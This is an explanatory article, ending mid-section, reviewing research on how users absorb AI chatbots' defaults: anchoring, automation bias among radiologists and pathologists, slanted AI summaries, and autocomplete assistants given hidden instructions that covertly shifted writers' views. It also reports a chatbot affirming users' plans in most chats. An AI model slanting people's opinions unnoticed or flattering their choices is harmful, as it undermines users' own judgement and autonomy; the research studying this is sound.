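# How people take on an AI's defaults without recognising the source

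## What does it mean to absorb a default from an AI?

A default is the option or view that a person starts from and keeps unless something prompts a change. People get defaults from upbringing, habit, colleagues and the layout of forms. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are a newer source. People ask them to compare products, summarise reviews, draft messages and weigh decisions, and the answers often lean systematically toward some options, values or framings, whether or not anyone intended it. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers now study whether users adopt that lean as their own starting point, carry it into later decisions and lose track of where it came from.

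In a hypothetical case, a woman with two job offers asks a chatbot to compare them. It gives her a table with salary in the top row, followed by benefits, hours, commute and team. She reads down the table and takes the better-paid job. Eight months later, her employer offers her a choice of two internal posts, and this time she doesn't consult an AI. She writes down the two salaries, sees which is higher, and checks the rest only for anything alarming. When a friend asks why she does it that way, she says she has always looked at money first.

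Maybe she has. Plenty of people put salary first without help from a chatbot, and the story alone cannot settle the matter. To establish that she absorbed this default from the AI, someone would have to show four separate things:

1. The chatbot's output has a lean. Salary comes first in most comparisons of this kind, for other users and other wordings too. Researchers can find this out by putting similar requests to the model many times.
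2. Her judgement moved. She gave salary more weight than she would have after a table in another order, or after no table. Nobody can run her life twice, so this takes an experiment with random assignment and a comparison group.
3. The movement carried over. Months later, deciding without the AI, she still gives salary the extra weight. This takes another test after the AI has gone.
4. She does not know the source. It would not occur to her that the chatbot had a part in it. This takes asking her, and then checking her answer against the influence that the experiment measured.

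Few studies look for both a shift in judgement and unawareness of it in the same people. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) observed a shift and signs of unawareness in the same 278 people. Participants rated four Amazon products on five-point scales three times: after reading the product description, after reading either an AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and after reading the other. The researchers had rewritten Amazon's own AI summaries into positive and negative versions, so they knew which way each one leaned. Product ratings moved toward the summary by 0.64 of a point on average, though about half of the individual ratings did not move. Participants consistently ranked the customer reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes had the larger effect on their ratings.

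Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance". That is a fair inference, but a person can find a source unhelpful and still know that it swayed them. The experiment also had no later session without the summaries, so it gives no evidence on whether the influence carried over.

People can recognise an AI's influence and still be swayed by it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) studied AI arguments that drew on users' personal information. Participants recognised what the AI was doing without being told, and acknowledged that it influenced them. They still gave up judgements they had already reasoned their way to, though there was no statistically significant rise in their trust in the AI or their confidence in the decision.

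*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiment, describes a similar chain. Its example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a language model where to buy groceries. The model suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation, when the newcomer's own beliefs might have led them to the cheaper ALDI. The newcomer keeps shopping at Waitrose and slowly comes to identify with a group whose tastes they never endorsed. The paper divides this process into uptake (the belief depends on the AI's output), formation (the person acts on it) and integration (it persists and guides other choices). The person need not be unaware of the dependence, but they can be, because it concerns what caused the belief, and they can feel entirely autonomous while it holds.

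### What research on defaults found before chatbots

Behavioural scientists have studied defaults for decades in a narrower sense, as what happens when a person does nothing. The best-known example is organ donation. In some countries people become donors only if they register (opt-in), while in others everyone is a donor unless they register a refusal (opt-out). In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared the two groups in Europe. The consent rate averaged about 15% in the four opt-in countries and 98% in the seven opt-out ones, according to the summary of their figures in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024). The rate was 12% in Germany and 99.98% in neighbouring Austria.

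Countries differ in many ways besides their donor forms, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people, who could change their status with one click. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% who stayed donors when they had to opt out and 79% who chose to donate when there was no default.

An Austrian who never opted out of organ donation may never have thought about it, so a 98% consent rate does not mean that 98% of people approve. Opt-out affects transplants far less than it affects consent rates, and may not affect them at all. Johnson and Goldstein estimated a rise from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Dallacker and colleagues followed five places that switched to opt-out (Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales) and, after allowing for a general upward trend, found no increase in deceased donors. *Does changing defaults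 save lives* (2019), a review more hopeful about opt-out, still treats it as one factor among many. So a default can determine what a registry records without changing much about what people think. Similarly, a user who accepts an AI's suggestion has not necessarily changed their mind about anything.

Defaults do last, though, when people keep doing nothing. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, an analysis of public drug insurance for low-income older Americans, estimates that 96% of beneficiaries follow their default plan when it changes from one year to the next. That shows an enrolment persisting, but the woman with the salary habit would have to show a preference that persists after the original choice is over.

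Researchers usually give three reasons why people stick with defaults. Doing so takes less effort, both in paperwork and in thought. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice. Finally, the default can act as a reference point, meaning that people treat the preselected option as something they already have and judge the alternatives by what they would lose in switching.

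*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. Results varied widely. Ten of the 58 were not statistically significant, and in two the default lowered uptake. Defaults had larger effects when their design suggested endorsement or made the option look like the status quo. Whether keeping the default was easier than switching made no detectable difference, but that result deserves little weight because two coders had to guess from each study's design which mechanisms were at work, and the studies hardly varied the effort of switching. Real policies do vary it. Chile, for example, went from a tick-box for refusing organ donation to a notarised statement.

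The reference-point explanation is the most directly relevant to a table with salary at the top, because of the light-bulb experiments in *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011). Participants imagined that a contractor had fitted their renovated home with one kind of bulb and would swap it for another kind without charging for labour. Incandescents were chosen by 43.8% of participants when they were already fitted, and by 20.2% when compact fluorescents were. Participants also wrote down their thoughts, and they gave more reasons for the bulb already in place and gave them earlier. According to the theory the experiments tested, people think of more reasons for the option they consider first, which makes reasons for the other option harder to recall.

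In their last experiment, Dinner and colleagues told people which bulb to make the case for first. When people were told to start with the default bulb, the default shifted choices by 39 percentage points. The shift fell to 7 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, when they were told to start with the other bulb. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the whole series used one imaginary scenario. Eric Johnson is an author of this study, the 2003 study and the meta-analysis, so they are not independent tests of each other. Still, the result makes it plausible that a table that lists pay first could change how many reasons about pay come to mind, though it is a guess that a finding about the order of options extends to the order of criteria.

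### Where the comparison with forms breaks down

Two of the three explanations apply fairly well to chatbots. Users may treat an answer as an endorsement, especially if they regard the model as an unbiased expert. The answer also gives them a first thing to think about, which overlaps with anchoring, the influence of an early value or answer on a later judgement. The third explanation, effort, applies in a different form, because the chatbot saves users the work of deciding which criteria matter.

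The default on a form is a single ticked box that anyone can point to, question and untick. *Choice without awareness* argues that even these defaults can act as "hidden persuaders", meaning that people can see the box and miss its effect on them. A chatbot's default is a tendency across thousands of answers, each of which can look sensible, and the wording changes with every request. A woman who sees one table with salary at the top can't tell whether the order reflects a general tendency, her own phrasing or chance. Her only way to opt out is to ask for a different order, which she would have to think of herself.

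Chatbot users also have an advantage over people filling in a form. A form's default takes effect when people do nothing, whereas someone consulting a chatbot is already reading its answer and can push back or ask what the table left out. How often users do so is an empirical question, and the organ-donation figures don't measure it.

### Persuasion, delegation and learning

Absorbing a default from an AI means being influenced by it, without argument, in a way that lasts. The chatbot made no argument to the woman. If it had argued that pay ought to come first, she could have recognised the argument and disputed it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes AI as a source of influence that can work "without coercion, recommendation, or incentive change" on decisions that people experience as their own.

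Or suppose she had told the chatbot to pick a job for her. She would then have knowingly delegated the choice, so she could take it back next time. Researchers use the word "delegation" in conflicting ways. For Guingrich and colleagues, it means that the AI does the research and the person keeps the final say. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use it almost in reverse, for cases where someone adopts an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision, such as evaluating a job offer, with little checking, comparison or thought. Their definition includes people who don't know they handed anything over, so it partly overlaps with absorption. They also concede that existing studies mostly measure willingness and self-reported use, and seldom observe reliance in decisions that matter.

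Learning is harder to separate from absorption. People forget where they learned most of what they know, so forgetting the source doesn't distinguish the two. A better test is whether the person remembers the reason for the habit. If the chatbot had explained that raises usually come as a percentage of base pay, so that a low starting salary makes later raises smaller too, and the woman remembered this, she learned something. She could also drop the rule where the reason doesn't apply, for instance when comparing two posts on the same fixed pay scale. If she remembered only the order of the rows, she will keep using it even there. Guingrich and colleagues worry about people who cannot explain in their own terms why they hold a belief. Real cases will often be mixed, with people half-remembering a reason and applying the habit more widely than the reason justifies.

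### When absorbing a default does harm

It is often reasonable to adopt the view of an accurate source without working everything out again, because nobody has time to do otherwise. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) hold in *Who's in Charge?* that neither deference nor losing a skill is a problem in itself, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. On their account, an interaction disempowers a user to the extent that it leads to inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically the user's, or actions that go against the user's values.

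Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort a user's picture of reality, among other effects. Severe potential for this distortion was the most common severe kind, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That is reassuring about dramatic cases but provides little evidence about absorbed defaults, because the researchers could examine only single transcripts. A mild lean that influences an offline choice months later would not show up in one.

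The simplest problem with absorbing a default is that the default may be wrong. If the salary figures in the table omitted bonuses, or if pay is a poor guide to whether this woman will like a job, she now repeats the mistake even when she isn't using the chatbot.

Even a lean that is factually harmless can be one she would reject if she saw it. Perhaps she has been ranking by pay but cares most about being home by five. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that users who treat outputs as neutral information "may unknowingly import these values" into their own decisions. One could check by showing her the pattern and asking whether she wants to keep ranking by pay. If she does, she seems to have no grounds for complaint. The check is imperfect, because months of ranking by pay may have changed the values behind her answer.

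The remaining harm can occur even when nobody makes an error or objects. If thousands of job-seekers take the same ordering from the same few models, their choices stop being independent and their mistakes no longer cancel out. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite work on "algorithmic monoculture" in which many decision-makers relying on one algorithm can end up worse off as a group, even though the algorithm makes each of them more accurate. Later models may then be trained on the choices those people make. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not think convergence is inevitable, since varied prompts, different models and distrust would all weaken it, and they insist on asking what the alternative was. For the woman with two offers, it might have been advice from a friend, who would also have had biases, but the next job-seeker would have asked a different friend.

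## How does an AI answer seen first pull a judgement?

The best-known demonstration of anchoring, the pull of an early value on a later judgement, used a number that clearly had no bearing on the question. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw the number 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

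Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number, move toward something more plausible and stop too early. This fits another of their demonstrations, in which high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard, either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same figures in rising order. Hardly anyone can finish that calculation in time, so the students presumably did the first few steps and extrapolated. Those who began with 8 × 7 had a larger running total by then, and they guessed higher than those who began with 1 × 2. Both groups guessed below the correct answer of 40,320.

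A rival explanation is that the effect works through memory. A person considering whether the figure could be 65% looks for reasons why it might be, then recalls those reasons most easily when making an estimate. Dinner and colleagues' light-bulb experiments support a similar process in choices, since the default lost most of its effect when people first had to argue for the other bulb.

Neither account explains all the results. Selective recall can't explain the students' multiplication, because there is no evidence to recall about the product of eight numbers. And if people stop adjusting early only to save effort, paying them for accuracy should have made them adjust further, but it didn't. Both processes probably occur, in proportions that depend on the task.

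Unlike the number on the wheel, an AI's answer may be right. Someone who moves toward a good adviser's estimate is learning from it. If a person's estimate and the AI's are equally accurate on average and their errors are independent, the average of the two has half the error variance of either one, so moving halfway is the best policy. Moving toward an AI's answer is therefore not a bias in itself. How people respond when the answer is wrong or one-sided is better evidence of bias.

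### Measuring the pull

Researchers usually measure the pull as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 40, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50. She has moved 10 of the 20 points between her estimate and the AI's, so the weight she gave the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. If she had settled on 35, the weight would have been −0.25, because she moved away from the AI's estimate. The weight is undefined when the AI's estimate equals her first one, because the formula divides by zero.

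The same formula, rearranged, gives the effect of a lean:

final estimate = (1 − weight) × first estimate + weight × advice

If an AI's estimates run 10 points too high on average and people give them a weight of 0.5, their final estimates will be 5 points higher than they would be with unbiased advice. This can happen even if no one accepts any of the AI's estimates outright.

People tend to move less than halfway from their own judgement towards the advice they are given. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite earlier research that found an average weight on advice of about 0.3. They also cite higher weights for advice from algorithms, about 0.45 in one study and 0.54 among general practitioners who used an AI to assess cancer risk, and take these as a sign that people adopt algorithmic advice more readily than human advice.

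Those figures come from different people doing different tasks, though. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compared sources within one forecasting experiment and found a weight of advice of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Both weights were 0.55 when estimated a second way. The estimation method made more difference than whether the advice came from an AI or a human, so small gaps between published weights don't mean much.

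### Skipping the check

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. Researchers, who first described it in aviation, distinguish errors of commission, in which a person adopts a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the chatbot's table had the wrong commute for one of the two jobs and the woman relied on it without looking at a map, she would make an error of commission. If the table left out pensions and she never thought to ask about them, she would make an error of omission. The experiments below mostly measure commission errors, because researchers can check whether people who saw a wrong answer adopted it. An AI's lean may often work through omission, for which there is less evidence.

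Anchoring distorts a person's own check of an AI's answer, whereas automation bias leads them to accept the answer in place of checking it. A radiologist who studies a scan carefully and still ends up too close to the AI's reading is anchored. One who glances at the scan and accepts the reading shows automation bias. Looking more carefully should help the second radiologist but might do little for the first. Rosbach and colleagues, however, treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias.

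How much an AI's answer sways people seems to depend a good deal on their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias by how people allocate attention, and found that they skip checks especially often under mental load. Effort matters too. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators reviewing AI-suggested labels accepted more wrong ones when they had to correct the errors they flagged.

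The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product, and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

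The suggestions shown to those radiologists did not come from a real AI, and the run of ten correct answers encouraged trust. A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had more reason to be careful. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

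According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, one group of doctors could consult error-free ChatGPT recommendations, and another could consult a set with errors in three of six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. Doctors with the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. If these scores average all six cases, as the design suggests, the loss on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations themselves, so using a newer model that may make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o would not change the result.

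However, the trial had no group without AI. Some of the 14-point gap could have arisen because correct recommendations helped the error-free group, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse doctors did with flawed advice than they would have done alone.

### Pathologists with an AI on the screen

Rosbach and colleagues first measured how experts performed without AI. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician member of staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before they run genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Experts normally judge it by eye, and they often disagree.

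Each participant first made estimates for 20 images alone. Two weeks later they made estimates for the same 20 with an AI's prediction and a display of the cells it had detected. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working detection model, and the researchers left its mistakes in. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

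On average, the AI helped. Without the countdown, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

Experts also gave up correct judgements to agree with wrong predictions. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. In 560 AI-aided estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. The AI was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 wrong switches as an automation bias rate of about 7%, in line with rates of 6% to 11% in earlier medical research. The 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so when the AI was wrong and the expert had been right, the expert switched more than 7% of the time.

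Time pressure did not change how often this happened, with 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without. The mean error was larger under the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but there were too few cases to test the difference formally.

Some of the 38 cases may not have involved a skipped check. An expert who first estimates 20% and then sees a prediction of 40% could settle on 30% through anchoring alone. That is only halfway to the prediction, but it crosses the 25% line.

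Rosbach and colleagues measured the pull with a normalised weight of advice. This is the distance a person's estimate moved, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining between the final estimate and the AI's, so it falls between 0 and 1. The mean was 0.51. It was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without, a statistically significant difference.

The researchers acknowledge that this measure ignores direction. Someone who starts at 40, sees the AI's 60 and then drops to 30 has moved away from the AI but still scores 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25. After two weeks, few people would repeat their first estimates exactly, even without seeing an AI prediction. A regression that accounts for direction gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate a weight of 0.55.

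Even 0.44 may be too high, because nobody did the second round unaided. An expert whose first estimate was off by chance will tend to land nearer the truth on a second look. A good AI prediction is also near the truth, so some of the movement toward it would have happened anyway. But the experts also moved toward the AI when this made their estimates worse, which a second look can't easily explain, though they moved less when its predictions were poor. This is better evidence of bias than the 0.51, which is close to what the halfway rule would give for an equally good, independent adviser.

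More experienced people relied on the AI less, by about 0.06 on the normalised scale for each step up a four-step measure of years in the field. People who felt sure of their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less, but those who felt sure with the AI on screen relied on it more. That confidence may have led them to follow the AI, or agreeing with the AI may have made them confident.

### Summaries of other people's words

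Many AI answers people read are summaries, which can be slanted by what they select even when every statement is true. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. Everyone assigned to a topic saw the same twelve results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the results on the page, so they gave readers no facts that the comparison group lacked.

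On a six-point scale, attitudes were 0.38 points more favourable after a benefits summary than with no summary, and 0.40 points less favourable after a harms summary. Both shifts were modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summaries also affected people's stated intentions and which policies they supported, but the benefits summary, tested separately, had no statistically significant effect on either.

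Whether a summary appeared at all mattered more than where it appeared on the page. Summaries at the top moved attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but this difference was clear only for the harms version. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. The page was a weak test of order, though, because participants could see a summary in the middle without reading everything above it.

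Researchers studied answers at the top of search pages before chatbots became common. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), American participants who knew little about Australian politics chose between two candidates for prime minister. Biased answer boxes shifted their voting preferences by as much as 38.6%, and having a box could reduce the time they spent searching and the number of results they clicked. The boxes stated outright that one candidate was better, which is closer to campaigning than to the selective emphasis of a summary. In the first experiment, the search results below the box also favoured the same candidate.

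Wang and colleagues controlled order more strictly in their Amazon experiment, showing each person the AI summary and the customer reviews one after the other. When the summary came first, ratings moved further toward what people had just read, by an extra 0.250 of a point for attitude to the product and 0.221 for intention to buy. These figures pool the effects of summaries and reviews. For summaries alone, coming first added 0.503 and 0.442. The pooled figures are about half as large because, according to an unplanned follow-up analysis, the reviews had the same effect in either position.

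The regression implies that a summary moved attitudes by about 0.39 points when people had already read the reviews, and by 0.89 when they had not. Negative summaries accounted for most of this. Shown first, a negative summary moved ratings by about 1.5 points on the five-point scale, and a positive one by 0.3. Positive summaries may have had less effect partly because ratings had less room to rise. Participants had just read the seller's own description, and someone who already rates a product 4 out of 5 can only go up by one.

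Wang and colleagues interpret the order effect as anchoring, but anchoring explains it only partly. If coming first gives an advantage, the reviews should have gained from it too. Perhaps a summary adds little once someone has read four detailed reviews, whereas the reviews still add plenty after a short summary.

When the reviews conflicted with the summary, people's judgements moved more toward the reviews than toward the summary. A shopper who keeps reading therefore has a good chance of recovering from a misleading summary, but many won't keep reading. Wang and colleagues cite Pew Research Center findings that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared in the results.

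### The decision at hand and the next one

In all of these experiments, people gave their judgements while they could still see the AI's answer or shortly afterwards. Xu and colleagues asked about raw milk right after people viewed the page, and did not ask again a month later. Rosbach and colleagues did not bring the pathologists back for a third round without the AI. The results are good evidence that an AI's answer can influence the decision it accompanies, but they don't show whether the influence lasts.

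The two accounts of anchoring suggest different guesses about how much an AI's answer affects later judgements. If people stop adjusting too soon, little should carry over, because a pathologist who started from 60% on one image has no reason to start there on the next. If anchoring works through selective recall, more might carry over. Someone who has just gone through the reasons against raw milk could remember them the next time the subject comes up, and the woman with the job offers could remember to look at pay.

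### When people ignore the answer

People can think highly of an AI's advice and still not act on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

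One reason may be that the chatbot rarely pushed people to change their minds. Participants in the advice groups had stated a preference before the conversation, and the chatbot affirmed their plans, explicitly or implicitly, in 87% of the chats. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Its advice showed little of its own lean towards donating, so the result is weak evidence about how more slanted advice would affect people.

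Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people became more averse to algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed humans overall. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It is compatible with automation bias, its apparent opposite, if people rely on a system until they notice its mistakes.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model, before answering those five again. The researchers chose which answer the model argued for, so that it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Trust started high and fell when the model proved wrong. When participants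 learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time.

Without that feedback, the always-wrong model still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one. Jones and colleagues had picked hard questions, on which people in a trial run scored 47% when choosing between two options, so participants would have struggled to catch the errors themselves. The models also argued for an assigned answer, which most chatbots don't do. But people often lack feedback outside the laboratory too. The woman with two job offers, for example, takes one and never finds out how the other would have gone.

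## Does writing with an AI change what the writer thinks?

People who write with an AI often put its words into text under their own name. Suppose the woman with two job offers emails her parents about her decision. She types "I'm taking the first job because", her email program suggests "the salary is higher", and she presses Tab to accept. Maybe that was her reason all along. Either way, she has now told her parents that she chose the job for the money, and she may believe it more firmly than she did before.

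Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether writing with an AI changes the writer's views in an experiment with 1,506 people in the United States. Waldron (2023), in the Cornell University article *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, calls the experiment the first to show that an AI writing tool can sway the writer's opinion. Participants saw an imitation Reddit page and wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an autocomplete assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text about a second and a half after they paused. For about half of these people, the researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and for the rest, that it is bad.

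When the researchers gave the model a single instruction at the start to favor one side, its suggestions still followed the writer's opinion whenever the writer argued strongly for the other. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Independent judges found that 86% of the resulting full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side.

Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue its side in their posts. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. Some paid participants may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, and haste explained part of the effect. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), posts written in less than 160 seconds shifted 0.38 toward the assistant's side, while those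 that took four to six minutes still shifted 0.20.

After the writing task, a survey asked participants for their own opinion. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants' opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each case, whereas the opinions expressed in their posts shifted by about 0.5. A text written with an AI can therefore suggest a larger change in its author's opinion than actually occurred.

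### The 2026 experiments

Four of the same researchers worked on a larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). It had two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The team registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, written for the psychology news site PsyPost.

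In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another had autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that also asked about unrelated subjects, to disguise the study's purpose.

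Participants answered on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), where 3 meant "not sure". On average, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the group without help. A difference of that size could result from about half the group moving one step, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes, or from fewer people moving further.

Writing with the autocomplete shifted people's views more than reading a list of the same arguments did, which suggests that learning about new arguments didn't cause the whole shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that some of the autocomplete's influence came from people working slanted views into their own writing.

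That is plausible, but the two groups also differed in other ways. A person can skim a list of arguments and forget half of it before starting the essay, whereas autocomplete suggestions appear one at a time throughout the writing, each fitted to the sentence in progress. This timing and repetition may explain some of the extra effect, and would also make a list more persuasive if it kept reappearing beside the page.

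The second experiment's 1,097 participants had stated their opinions weeks before they wrote anything, so the researchers could compare each person's later opinion with their earlier one. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued the sentence to say that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

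People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its position, while those who wrote alone did not. Since the 2023 study, the effect has appeared with three models and on several topics, including a second topic that Waldron says the original team tested, so it is unlikely to be specific to one question or model. But all of these attitude results come from overlapping teams using similar writing software, so they don't rule out a problem with the shared method.

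### Warnings, and what writers noticed

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before they wrote, and others right after, that the assistant was biased. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," the senior author, Mor Naaman, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have protected people against misinformation.

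The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings, because its 1,097 participants were split among at least four groups (no assistant, assistant alone, warning before and warning after). It is still good evidence that a general warning doesn't remove most of the effect.

A warning may help people reject a bad suggestion without helping them think of what the suggestions left out. Someone who learns that an assistant's suggestions lean against the death penalty can look more critically at one that calls it cruel. But she still has to think of the arguments for the death penalty herself, while the assistant keeps suggesting more against it.

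Warnings also failed in a study by a separate team. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to write political opinion paragraphs and then edit an AI's version until it reflected their view. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing and again before choosing between the two versions. It said, for example, that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Writers without the pop-up edited 23% of the AI paragraphs, and the pop-up did not reliably change that share or how often writers preferred the AI's version to their own. The study measured what people were willing to put their names to, not what they believed afterwards.

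Most participants in the autocomplete experiments did not notice the assistant's slant. In 2026, about three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. In 2023, people whose own view matched the assistant's were the least likely to notice its slant. Of these, 10% said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with the assistant. However, the people whose view matched were more likely to say the assistant had inspired or changed their argument (34%, compared with about 20%).

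These answers are weaker evidence of unawareness than they look. "Reasonable and balanced" combines two judgements, and a person can find one-sided suggestions reasonable. The denials of influence may also be partly true. If a minority of participants changed their views a lot and the others didn't change theirs, the average would still shift, and most participants could truthfully say that the AI had not affected them. A shift among the people who denied being influenced would be stronger evidence.

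In a side result from 2023, Jakesch and colleagues found that participants' memories of their earlier opinions differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on which side the assistant took. The researchers asked about these opinions only after the task, because stating a view beforehand might have made people stick to it. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal, so some people had probably revised their memory of what they used to think, although the difference is small enough that chance could account for some of it. If the difference is real, these writers would see no change to explain, because as far as they could remember they had always held the view.

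### Why writing might change an attitude

Long before AI autocomplete existed, psychologists had several theories about how people's own statements change their attitudes. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the 2026 study's lead author, told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify which theory explained the effect. But the theories make different predictions, and some of the results are relevant to them.

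According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when they notice a conflict between what they believe and what they have said or done. A woman who doubts the value of standardised tests but has just written an essay praising them can't easily take the essay back, so she eases the discomfort by deciding that tests aren't so bad. The theory predicts that views shift most among people who wrote against their earlier view, and hardly at all among people who already agreed with the AI, since they have no conflict to resolve.

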